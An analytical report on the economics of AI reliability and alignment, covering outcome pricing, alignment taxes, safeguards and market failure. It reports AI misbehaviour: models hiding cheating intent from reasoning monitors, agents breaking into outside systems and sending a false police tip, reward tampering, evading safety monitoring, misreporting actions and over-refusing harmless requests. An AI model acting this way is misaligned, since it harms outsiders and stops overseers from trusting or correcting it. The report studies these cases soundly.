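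Customers gain far more than the supplier from a higher resolution rate. Intercom's chief executive put the full cost of having a person resolve a query at $26, so each extra percentage point of conversations resolved saves the customer about $2,600 in staff costs per 10,000 conversations and adds only $99 in fees. Competition keeps the fee low. In April 2026, the software company HubSpot switched from charging $1.00 per conversation to $0.50 per resolved conversation.

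The company that built the underlying model may gain nothing when Fin becomes more reliable. If Intercom buys tokens from an AI developer, it pays for the same number whether Fin resolves 35% of conversations or 65%. Intercom's chief AI officer credited better models with only a couple of the 30 or so points the rate had risen. Most of the reliability that Fin's customers pay for seems to come from Intercom's own work, and Intercom collects the money. That could change if developers sell results themselves. OpenAI has begun to let some large customers pay only when its AI completes a task, according to The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works*.

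Payment by result also penalizes the vendor when its agent gives up, but it is less effective against the most expensive failures, in which the agent is confidently wrong and the customer doesn't notice. Intercom counts a query as resolved if the customer leaves without asking for more help. By that definition, the Air Canada customer who received wrong advice about bereavement fares might well have counted as a success, because he left satisfied and bought a ticket.

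In March 2026, Intercom widened what it charges for. Intercom's *From resolutions to outcomes* (2026) explains that some customers require a person to confirm actions such as changing a subscription. Under the old rule, Intercom would earn nothing in these cases, even if Fin, its AI agent, did all the preparation. Now it earns its fee when Fin completes the steps the customer set and hands over as instructed, so Intercom no longer loses the fee because its agent stops where the customer wants it to. Zendesk has gone further with a new plan, still in early access, that charges from $0.99 for a resolved query whether AI, a person or both resolved it.

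Contracts that charge by outcome are still unusual. Rike and Buchanan cite a survey in which 23% of companies building AI products used them, up from 18% six months earlier. Decagon, which sells customer-service agents, says most of its customers prefer to pay per conversation even though it offers payment per resolution. These customers may want predictable bills, or to avoid arguments about what counts as resolved, but they are accepting the risk of paying for conversations that don't resolve the problem.

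Guarantees work in a similar way. Intercom's *Fin Guarantee* (2025) offers new customers a refund of up to $1 million within 90 days if they have used Fin in at least 250 paid conversations. Intercom also promises to pay $1 million to large customers in a special programme if Fin fails to resolve 65% of their queries. Fin's average resolution rate across all customers is 67%, so this is a real risk for Intercom. But customers have to apply, so Intercom can turn away those whose queries look too difficult.

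Insurers could in principle price the hidden failures. In the earlier cost model, a missed error costs $1,000, so an insurer would have to charge at least $10 per task to cover a model that is right 99% of the time, but only $1 for one that is right 99.9% of the time. The more reliable model would save its user $9 per task in premiums, and its developer could charge the user part of that saving.

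Insurance against AI failures is new. In 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London began to offer a policy, designed by the start-up Armilla, that covers losses when an AI tool performs worse than it did when the insurer assessed it. The policy does not cover losses from errors the tool was already making. Insurers also risk many claims at once, because one faulty model can fail for thousands of customers on the same day. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns that the insurance industry as a whole may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

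### Does trust explain Anthropic's business customers?

Anthropic is the best commercial evidence that customers will pay more for safety. Its founders left OpenAI partly over safety, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says they then found that their safety work also appealed to companies. "Businesses value trust and reliability," he told Fortune in late 2025.

Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, reports that a survey by Menlo Ventures found Anthropic had roughly one third of the enterprise market, ahead of OpenAI at 25% and Google at around 20%. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, and OpenAI disputed the figures. Data that the two companies gave their investors in mid-2025 showed a narrower lead, with Anthropic earning $3.1 billion from businesses that connect their software to its models and OpenAI earning $2.9 billion.

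A Salesforce executive told Kahn that Salesforce's own customers, especially in finance and health care, had pushed it towards Anthropic because they considered Claude more secure. Kahn adds that independent safety tests supported that view. Kate Jensen, who runs Anthropic's business in the Americas, said that many customers prefer Claude because it rarely hallucinates and does what they ask. Those qualities are what this report means by reliability, though Jensen's job is to sell Claude.

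The other customers in Kahn's article mostly talk about Claude's skill. The design company Figma chose Claude for a tool that builds apps because Claude wrote better code, but kept OpenAI's and Google's models for other features. IBM valued how well Claude handled old programming languages. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, switched some office features to Claude because it was better at spreadsheets and presentations. If these companies had chosen Claude mainly because they trusted Anthropic, Figma would have had less reason to keep using OpenAI's and Google's models.

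Distribution also helped. Amazon, which had committed to invest $8 billion in Anthropic, built Claude into its cloud service, the world's largest, so many companies could use the model with data they already stored there. The consulting firms Deloitte and Cognizant were helping sell Claude.

If Anthropic's lead comes from a reputation for safety, it should be largest in regulated industries and survive a rival's better coding model. If it comes from coding skill, it should shrink when rivals catch up. If it comes from distribution, it should be largest among Amazon's cloud customers. Nobody seems to have published market shares broken down in all these ways. The shift to xAI among programmers on OpenRouter fits the coding explanation, though price played a part. Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026, which Mowshowitz links to models that users disliked, also fits that explanation.

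Buyers also weigh price against trust. Kahn found that most companies would pay more for even slightly better accuracy on essential tasks, but IBM's Rob Thomas said that a coding product built only on Claude would probably have been too expensive. Forrester reports that some organisations have cut back on Claude Code because of its cost, and advises buyers to avoid long contracts and consider several developers' models.

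The evidence supports a modest version of Amodei's claim. Trust probably leads cautious buyers to consider Anthropic, and dependable instruction-following helps keep them. But its models' coding ability and their availability through Amazon could explain much of Anthropic's lead, even if customers pay nothing extra for safety.

### When customers object to safeguards

Some customers want a model that its developer considers less well behaved. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o flatter its users. OpenAI had released the update partly because the people who tried it beforehand seemed to like it. Giving users whatever they prefer in a short trial would sometimes make models less truthful.

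The bigger protest came in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users complained that they had lost a warm and familiar companion, and OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers within days. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure understates the demand, because people without a subscription could no longer select GPT-4o.

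Some of these users were paying for the flattery that OpenAI was trying to reduce. Others objected because they liked GPT-4o's tone or had built habits and prompts around the model. For them, its overnight removal was a failure of dependability. A business that uses a model to review contracts has more reason to dislike flattery, since a reviewer that approves everything is useless.

A more ordinary complaint is that models refuse harmless requests, which fails the customer as surely as a wrong answer does. Users of Claude 2 mocked it for refusing to explain how to "kill" a running program, a standard term in computing. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it admitted that earlier models had often refused unnecessarily and advertised the new ones as less likely to do so. Fewer refusals were a selling point, but better judgement about which requests are dangerous also makes a safeguard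 more precise.

Data retention is harder to improve in this way. A developer that keeps customers' prompts for a time can search them for signs of misuse, but a bank or law firm may have promised its clients that no outsider will store their information. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's prospectus discusses this problem for its Fable model, but neither he nor any of the usage studies estimates how many sales developers lose because of retention rules.

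### Who controls the model?

In the most public dispute over safeguards, the customer wanted fewer limits on use. The US Department of Defense wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the department designated the company a supply-chain risk (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

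The government says that elected leaders and the law should decide how the armed forces use a tool, and that a supplier should not be able to restrict that use. It also argued in court that Anthropic's ability to influence its models after delivery was a security risk. Anthropic replied that current models are too unreliable to control weapons without human involvement, that mass domestic surveillance threatens basic liberties, and that the government was punishing the company for its views.

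In August, a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. On 13 October, Anthropic requested a rehearing by the full appeals court (*Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, The Next Web, October 2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, November 2026).

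Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could lead customers to delay or cancel purchases, or demand extra contractual protection. Companies list such risks to protect themselves legally, so the warning is not evidence that many customers left. Anthropic's quarterly revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026. Revenue might have grown faster without the dispute, and some customers may have admired the refusal, but the dispute can't have had an overwhelming effect on total sales.

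The case shows why "controllable" can mean opposite things to a buyer and a developer. Customers want an agent that obeys their rules, stays within the permissions they set, and behaves the same way until they choose to upgrade. Intercom's new pricing suggests that they will pay for some of this. But developers also keep control through usage policies, refusals, monitoring, and the power to change or withdraw a model. These controls may lead customers to pay less, and the Pentagon saw them as a reason not to buy.

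A filter that stops outsiders from tricking Claude into revealing company secrets also lets Anthropic block requests it considers dangerous. Salesforce's customers valued the added security, but a security researcher may look for another model if the filter blocks a legitimate test. Open models give customers the most control, since the developer can't withdraw a copy that a company runs on its own computers. This control may explain some of their growth on OpenRouter, although their low price is probably the larger reason.

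## What does alignment cost the companies that do it?

Safeguards lose developers some sales, use staff time and computing power, and cause delays. Some of these drawbacks shrank quickly once developers worked on them, and some alignment training has repaid its cost many times over. Delays are harder to reduce, and they grew in 2026.

### The idea of an alignment tax

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, used the idea of an alignment tax in a 2019 talk to divide up the problem of making AI go well. In *Current work in AI alignment* (2020), he treats the tax as the cost of insisting on AI systems aligned with human values. Society can get companies and governments to pay the tax, for example through an agreement that all of them will, or researchers can reduce it. They can favour kinds of AI that are easier to align, or find better ways to align the kinds that companies already build.

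The best case in this scheme seemed to be a tax of zero, which would leave no reason to release an unaligned system. Two years later, Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found signs that the tax could be negative. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), they used a very light method of alignment, putting 14 invented conversations with a polite and accurate assistant (about 4,600 words in all) before each task. They compared models' scores with and without this text.

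On two sets of Python problems, small models did worse with the conversations, which seemed to confuse them. The two largest models, with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), did noticeably better. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, models of every size lost a little accuracy, though changes in formatting affected the scores far more. Askell and colleagues warned that stronger methods might reduce performance more.

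### Three kinds of tax

Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, distinguished three kinds of alignment costs in a 2022 post, *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. Two of his examples concern InstructGPT, a version of the GPT-3 model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions.

| Tax | What the developer loses | Leike's example |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | The aligned model is worse at something | Restrictions on the image generator DALL·E 2 got in the way of some legitimate uses |
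| Development | Staff time, computing power and payments to people who rate answers | InstructGPT cost roughly 5% to 20% as much to develop as GPT-3 |
| Time to deployment | Time between having a trained model and having one fit to release | This took about nine months for GPT-3, and later about three |

Leike suggests measuring the performance tax by the extra computing power an aligned model needs to match the unaligned one. If the aligned model has to attempt every task twice and keep the better answer, the tax is 100%. If it needs four attempts on one task in ten, he puts the tax at 40%, but that is only three extra attempts for every ten tasks, so it should be 30%.

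Leike worries that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers who connect their software to a model can easily switch to another. Midjourney and Stable Diffusion launched with fewer restrictions than their rival DALL·E 2, and more people used them. Leike accepts that this is only a correlation, and Stable Diffusion was also free to download.

Demirer and colleagues measured how customers respond to price by comparing companies that host the same open model. If a developer's customers responded the same way, raising prices by 10% to cover the cost of alignment would lose it about a tenth of its usage. That would be a serious loss, but the developer could survive it.

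A developer might accept a much higher tax on work it does for itself. Leike imagines using AI to do the alignment research for the next model. If that research would otherwise cost 1% of the model's budget, a tax of 1,000% would raise the cost to only 11% of the budget.

### How InstructGPT showed both a tax and a gain

GPT-3 learned to continue text, which is not the same as doing what someone asks. When a user asked what a list in a piece of code was for, it replied with four multiple-choice options. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI changed this with the help of about 40 contractors:

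1. The contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them.
2. They ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and a second model learned to predict their rankings.
3. The first model then practised on more prompts, with the second model's predictions as its reward.

This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Its results were mixed:

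| Test | InstructGPT compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|
| Preference, both models with 175 billion parameters | People preferred InstructGPT's answer 85% of the time |
| Preference, InstructGPT with only 1.3 billion parameters | People still preferred InstructGPT |
| Adding information that wasn't in the source text | 21% of answers, down from 41% |
| Reading comprehension and French-to-English translation | Worse |
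| Social bias | No significant improvement |

The lower scores probably arose because the reward measured only what the contractors liked, so nothing in that stage preserved other skills. Ouyang and colleagues recovered much of the loss by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training, in which it predicted ordinary text. Scores improved on every affected benchmark, and InstructGPT overtook GPT-3 on one, a test of common sense. It remained behind on translation and reading comprehension. The researchers also tried the simpler remedy of a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model, but this lowered the answers' reward scores and never fully restored the reading scores.

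The same training therefore imposed a tax on some tasks and brought a gain on others. The computing power needed per word is roughly proportional to a model's size, so the small InstructGPT needed less than 1% as much as GPT-3 to write answers that people preferred to GPT-3's. On Leike's measure, that is a tax of about minus 99%, though the tax on translation was still positive.

The effect on revenue depends on which of these tasks customers pay for. In OpenAI's sample of prompts from users, 46% were requests to write something and 11% were requests for ideas. Only 2.6% were questions about a supplied passage, which is roughly what the reading tests measure. OpenAI gained far more from the improvement in following instructions than it lost from lower scores on those tests.

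The gain also took little computing power. The final training runs for the largest InstructGPT model used about 2% as much as GPT-3's original training. Leike's estimate of 5% to 20% covers the whole project, so much of the cost was probably staff, contractors and trial runs.

But InstructGPT was better at following instructions than at avoiding harm, and people preferred it mainly because it did what they asked. In most cases it complied even when the result could cause harm, and when a user asked for toxic text, its output was more toxic than GPT-3's.

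### Can alignment pay for itself?

The case for a negative alignment tax starts with RLHF. Researchers developed it partly for safety, and leading developers now use it or something similar because models without such training are hard to sell. In 2022, Anthropic reported that this kind of training made its large models more capable, while models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters lost some ability. Askell and colleagues' coding tests showed the same pattern.

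AE Studio's *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI* (2025) lists ten papers as evidence that alignment improves performance. In one, a model trained with feedback on whether each step of its reasoning was correct got better at mathematics, and its reasoning became easier to follow. In another, a small model trained to find mistakes wrote better critiques than much larger models.

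Some of the ten are weaker support. One paper averages a model's parameters from before and after RLHF to preserve its abilities, which reduces the alignment tax but doesn't make it negative. In another, a model generates and recombines plans until it finds a good one, which improves planning but has no obvious connection to safety. AE Studio does alignment research and wants governments to fund more of it, so it has an interest in a broad definition.

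A related idea is to look for *alignment windfalls*, investments that should help align future, more powerful AI and also raise a company's profits within about a year. For example, Elicit, which sells an AI research assistant, breaks jobs such as reviewing scientific papers into small steps that a person can inspect. Its customers stake their reputations on the results, so they want this transparency anyway.

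The main objection is that alignment can still cost something even when the same technique serves both purposes. An agent that thinks through the consequences of an action before taking it is more effective because it notices plans that won't work. But checking whether the plan would also harm someone takes a little longer.

The size of the alignment tax depends on which model we compare the aligned one with. Suppose customers would pay $10 for a raw model, $100 for one trained only to be helpful, and $97 for one also trained to refuse dangerous requests. The aligned model is then worth $87 more than the raw model but $3 less than the helpful one. No major developer now sells a raw model as its main product, so the $3 loss is the figure that affects developers' decisions.

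Alignment work can also be profitable and still earn a company less than another use of the money. If a company spends $10 million on alignment and brings in $15 million as a result, it makes a profit. But if spending the same money on speed would have brought in $20 million, choosing alignment costs the company $5 million.

Supporters can reply that a company that wants the commercial benefit will adopt the technique, and that its motives don't matter if the safety comes too. This argument works when the commercial benefit and the safety are hard to separate, as they are for a research tool whose customers need accurate sources. It works less well for RLHF, which can train a model towards whatever the raters reward, and which helped to produce the flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

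### What safety measures have cost recently

Early results for reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, looked discouraging. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained an open reasoning model to refuse harmful requests. Training on short, direct refusals cut the share of harmful answers from about 60% to under 1%, but average accuracy on difficult mathematics and science questions fell by about 31 percentage points. Training on safety examples that included reasoning lowered accuracy by only about 7 points, but the model still gave harmful answers about 31% of the time.

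Choosing better safety examples seems to prevent most of this loss in reasoning ability. For *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) selected 1,000 examples in which a model reasons about a written policy before deciding whether to help. Training open reasoning models on these raised their safety scores by an average of 40% and lowered their reasoning scores by an average of only 1.1%. *Safety Tax* used different models and tests, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that much of the loss it found came from teaching a reasoning model to answer without reasoning. Neither study tested the much larger models that the leading developers sell, and those developers can mix safety training with other training instead of adding it at the end.

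Alignment also reduces performance when it leads models to refuse harmless requests, which is called *over-refusal*. *OR-Bench* (Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 models on prompts that sound dangerous but aren't. The models that refused the most toxic requests also tended to refuse the most harmless ones, with a rank correlation of nearly 0.9. So at the time, developers mostly made models safer by making them more cautious about everything.

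Anthropic's filters show how far this cost can fall. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes separate models that check Claude's inputs and outputs, mainly to stop people from getting help with chemical or biological weapons. An early version refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Anthropic then improved the filters and described a new generation in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, published in January 2026.

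| | 2025 filters | 2026 filters |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals in ordinary use | 0.38 percentage points more than without filters | 0.05% of requests |
| Extra computing power | 23.7% | about 1% |

In automated tests, the 2025 filters cut the success rate of attempts to get round Claude's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%. The newer system uses less computing power because it first runs a quick check that reuses calculations Claude has already made, and sends only suspicious exchanges to a filter that needs more. Anthropic tested both systems itself. The 2025 rise in refusals was small enough to be due to chance, but the fall in computing use is too large to be explained that way.

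Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026. If that didn't already include the cost of filters, and every request had to pass through them, the 2025 version would have added about $570 million, or 3.5% of revenue, and the 2026 version about $24 million, or 0.15%.

Keeping a model's reasoning readable has a less familiar cost. Developers can have another model read the reasoning and look for misconduct. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025) with a model that had learned to cheat on programming tests, for example by making the program stop before the tests ran. A monitor that could read the reasoning caught 95% of the cheating, compared with 60% for one that saw only the model's actions and output.

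Baker and colleagues strongly penalised a model in training whenever its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. The model learned to hide the intention and kept cheating. They recommend that developers mostly avoid training the reasoning directly, even though doing so might improve performance or make the reasoning fit to show to customers. They call these forgone benefits the *monitorability tax*.

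Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025), also at OpenAI, describe one way to pay this tax in *Monitoring Monitorability*. A developer can replace a large model with a smaller one that produces longer reasoning. The smaller model can be equally capable, and its longer reasoning is easier to monitor, but the total computing cost is higher. For example, if it costs half as much per word but generates three times as many words, the tax is 50%. The real figure varies with the models and the task, and customers also wait longer for an answer.

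### Delayed and shelved models

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to press on with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Wall Street Journal). OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

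OpenAI has not published an estimate of what this cost. Its next model, GPT-6.2, came out on 17 November, so customers waited roughly three to seven weeks longer for an upgrade. At an annualised revenue of $50 billion, OpenAI takes in a little under $1 billion a week. If GPT-6.1 would have raised revenue by 5%, a five-week delay cost about $240 million in sales. Customers might also have moved to rivals and stayed there. OpenAI's revenue was flat that autumn, which is consistent with these losses but could have other causes.

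The estimate leaves out the losses a release could have caused. Businesses don't want an agent that misreports its actions or exceeds its instructions, as the deletion of Jason Lemkin's database showed. If GPT-6.1 had done the same to a large customer, OpenAI could have lost more in trust than it gained in early sales. Jain described the model as not reliable enough to release safely. Part of the apparent alignment tax was therefore ordinary quality control, which any company that sells to businesses has to pay for.

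Other delays had less to do with what customers want. According to TechSpot, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August because it judged the model's hacking abilities "critical", and by then OpenAI's own agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face and others. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* adds that the company had no date for resuming its largest reinforcement learning run. Many customers would have been happy to use the model anyway, since the risk was mostly to other people.

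OpenAI acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its stricter requirements are slowing releases. A model must now pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff and another before its public release. The company benefits from appearing careful, but the shelved model supports its claim.

How much delay a developer will accept depends partly on its rivals. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as Fortune (2025) reported. Christiano's first response is meant to solve this problem. If every developer has to wait, none loses customers to a less careful rival, although all receive the revenue later. In 2026, OpenAI said it would support compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop, even if models then improved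 more slowly.

### Which costs last?

A developer pays some of these costs once, others for every model, and others for every request.

| Cost | When the developer pays | Direction so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building training software, finding methods and collecting the first data | Mostly once | Later models reuse much of it |
| Alignment training and safety tests | For every model | Cheaper for a given method, but stronger models need more tests |
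| Lost ability after safety training | For every model, and then whenever customers use it | Falling in tests on open models |
| Filters and refusals of harmless requests | For every request | Falling fast at Anthropic |
| Monitoring of reasoning | For every request that the developer monitors | Unclear |
| Delay | For every release | Rising at OpenAI in 2026 |
| Abandoning a finished model | Occasionally | Too rare to show a trend |

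The one-off costs matter least to a large developer, which can spread them over its later sales. Leike expected most of the cost of developing alignment training not to depend on a model's size, so it should shrink as a share of the budget as models grow. A small company with one product has fewer sales to spread these costs over, though it can build on an open model that someone else has aligned.

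Alignment costs that a developer incurs on every request grow with sales, so even a small percentage added to each request can become the largest alignment expense. These costs are also the easiest to reduce, because the developer can measure them every day and keeps whatever it saves.

Alignment costs that have fallen can rise again when a method stops working, as Leike notes about his own figures. OpenAI cut the time needed for alignment training from nine months to three by reusing data and software, but RLHF relies on people being able to tell good answers from bad ones. Once models do work that people can't easily judge, developers will have to pay again to develop new methods.

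Delay is the hardest cost to predict. Better tools can speed up each safety test, but a more capable model needs more tests because it can do more damage. eWeek quotes Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, as saying that the company's requirements "vary with the level of risk that we see". If they do, each stronger model will have to meet more requirements unless safety methods improve at least as fast as the models.

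## Which alignment work would buyers not pay for?

Some alignment work has paid for itself, so perhaps customers who want dependable models will also fund the work that keeps dangerous ones in check. That argument needs five premises:

1. Buyers suffer when a model misbehaves.
2. They can tell which models misbehave.
3. They bear the cost of the misbehaviour themselves.
4. The improvements they pay for also prevent dangerous behaviour.
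5. Developers earn the reward before serious harm happens.

If one of these is false for some kind of alignment work, buyers will pay for too little of it, though they may still fund other kinds.

### When misbehaviour helps the buyer

Buyers often do suffer from AI failures. Air Canada had to compensate a customer its chatbot had misled, and Replit's agent deleted Jason Lemkin's database. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 partly because of faults that most businesses would hate.

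But some misbehaviour is profitable for the buyer. Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that Claude Fable 5, in a simulated business, found excuses for fixing prices, which it had earlier called unethical. A real company whose agent did this would earn more at its customers' expense. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (Baum, Binkytė and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical email agent that must keep its messages confidential while it negotiates a deal. When the talks stall, the agent could close the deal by leaking a message.

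A sensible company would not want an agent that fixes prices or leaks information if the company expects someone to find out, because price-fixing is illegal and leaks destroy trust.

### Two models that pass the same tests

Buyers are good at noticing frequent faults. Programmers see when code doesn't run, and users complained about the flattering version of GPT-4o within days.

Rare faults are harder for customers to detect. Suppose two models behave identically in every test a customer can run, but one always acts as its user intends, while the other would act against its user in rare, high-stakes situations, such as when it controls a large payment and nobody is watching. To be 95% confident that such incidents happen less than once in a million tasks, a customer would need to observe about three million tasks without one. No number of tests is enough if the model can recognise a test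 and behaves well during it.

Baum and colleagues argue that training has the same blind spot and compare it to a speed camera, which makes drivers slow down only where it can catch them. Training can penalise a leak only if a reviewer or an automatic check notices it. The table applies this to two versions of the email agent.

| Situation | Agent that never leaks | Agent that leaks only when nobody would notice | Effect on training |
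|---|---|---|---|
| Checks would notice a leak | Keeps the secret | Keeps the secret | Equal reward |
| Checks would miss a leak | Keeps the secret, and the deal stays stalled | Leaks and closes the deal | More reward for the agent that leaks |
| Nobody scores the work | Keeps the secret | Leaks when it pays | None |

Training therefore never favours the agent that always keeps the secret, and it favours the other one whenever an unnoticed leak is the only way to finish the task. Baum and colleagues argue that good behaviour in tests can't rule out such leaks, though they don't claim that any particular model behaves this way. Researchers can also look for evidence inside a model, but so far that evidence is weak.

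Because customers can't tell the two models apart, the models sell at the same price. The economist George Akerlof described the consequences in 1970 using the market for used cars, some of which are defective ("lemons"). CORE Econ's *Unit 10 Market successes and failures* illustrates his argument with ten cars worth $0, $1,000 and so on up to $9,000. Buyers who can't judge quality will pay at most the average value, $4,500. If owners sell only for more than half of what their car is worth, the owner of the $9,000 car keeps it, which lowers the average to $4,000. At that price the owner of the $8,000 car withdraws too, and this continues until only the worthless car is for sale.

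*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) applies the model to AI systems. Buyers will pay the average value of good and bad systems, weighted by how common each is, and developers of good systems leave if that average falls below their costs.

Suppose a year's use of a sound model is worth $100,000 to a company. A flawed model looks the same to buyers but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a $60 million loss, so it is worth $40,000 on average. The sound model costs its developer $75,000 to supply, and the flawed one costs $30,000. If half the models on the market are sound, buyers will pay up to $70,000, and the developer of the sound model loses money on every sale. It has to leave the market or drop the extra alignment work. Only flawed models remain, although a customer who could recognise a sound one would pay $80,000 for it. The developer of the sound model can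 stay only if buyers believe that at least 58% of models are sound.

AI differs from used cars in two ways that make the problem harder. The buyer of a bad car soon finds out, but a hidden fault in a model may not appear for years. Akerlof's sellers also know what they are selling. AI developers may not, and they can't honestly certify a quality they can't measure. Anthropic admitted in September that its pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment as severe as some Claude models showed when they broke into outside companies' systems during security exercises.

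Reputation is the best reason to think the market could still work. A developer sells to the same customers for years, and a single proven betrayal could ruin it, so it has a reason to look for hidden faults. But until a betrayal comes to light, a rival that doesn't look for faults can sell at the same price with lower costs.

### When outsiders pay

Customers have the least reason to pay for alignment when misalignment would harm someone else. Two cases from 2026 involved public agencies that had not asked for an AI agent's help.

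In June, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. It retrieved some non-public data, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI had documented the breach internally by 12 August but did not email the agency until 10 September, nearly twelve weeks after the breach. The Australian prime minister said this had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026).

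In July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, and that the police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them in October.

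The direct damage was small in both cases. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described the real-world impact of the police tip and similar cases as minimal. But the agencies' staff still had to investigate. The developers were running both agents themselves, so no customer had a reason to complain, demand a refund or switch to a rival.

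Even when alignment work has a buyer, the buyer will pay only to avoid its own losses. Suppose some alignment work costs $10 million and would prevent $50 million of expected harm, of which customers would bear $5 million. Customers will pay at most $5 million, so the developer has no commercial reason to do the work, although society would gain a net $40 million.

Developers face some consequences for harming outsiders. The Medicare breach led Australia to set up a taskforce and strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027. Anthropic said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. But this pressure works only if the public learns what happened, and in both cases the victims learned of it from the developer.

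A developer that searches less for incidents will also have fewer to report. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records for break-ins that happened during security tests, and found three of the four it now knows of. It found the fourth while collecting records for METR, then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious. A company that stopped after the first search would have reported only three break-ins and looked slightly safer.

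### Does fixing visible faults fix hidden ones?

Customers might still unintentionally fund protection against hidden and external harms, if the training they pay for also prevents those harms. The strongest evidence for this comes from an experiment in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The company deliberately trained a large model on 80 sets of tasks in which the model could earn rewards by cheating.

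The resulting model cheated, and in simulations it also broke out of its test environment, attacked other companies' systems, tampered with its own reward and tried to get around safety monitoring. The same model before this training, and several models that Anthropic sells, misbehaved less. Customers dislike cheating because it produces code that passes its tests but doesn't work. A developer that removes flawed training tasks to please customers may also prevent much worse behaviour.

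Newer models have improved as well. Anthropic simulated its most serious incident and found that Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic thinks better training tasks are probably responsible. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, so they might take such actions less often on the real internet. But during the real incident, Mythos 5 also kept stating that its environment was simulated, despite strong evidence that it was not.

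Other research suggests that training can remove the visible part of a problem and leave the rest. OpenAI found that a model penalised for revealing an intention to cheat learned to hide it. Baum and colleagues cite a 2025 attempt to train models not to scheme. The models improved, but they also got better at recognising tests, and the two effects were hard to separate. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) describes a 2025 finding that models which become misaligned in training often look aligned in safety tests but pursue other goals elsewhere. Anthropic has reported substantial progress on its original tests for blackmail, but later case studies describe agents that altered records or hid changes to code.

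Customer demand can also make models less aligned. Baum and colleagues use *goal pressure* to mean how strongly training rewards finishing a task over honestly reporting that it is impossible. Higher goal pressure increases the incentive to break rules. Anthropic classed most of the incidents in its October report as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it should stop. Yet many buyers want persistence, and contracts that pay only for resolved queries reward it, though Intercom now also charges for proper handovers.

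In *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, Kinne (2026) describes a paper in which Anthropic researchers argue that advanced systems will fail unpredictably rather than by steadily pursuing a wrong goal. If so, dangerous failures would resemble the ordinary unreliability that customers already pay to reduce, and it would be more plausible that the same work could fix both. Kinne wants the claim examined more closely before it shapes policy. The break-ins fit it only partly. Claude worked on each exercise for between 10 and 34 hours, which is hardly random failure, but Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond its assigned task.

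### What safety benchmarks measure

If safety came automatically with the abilities customers want, safety scores should rise along with capability scores. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) tested this on chat models of that period. The paper calculated a capability score for each model from 12 standard tests, then measured how closely the models' ranks on safety benchmarks matched their capability ranks.

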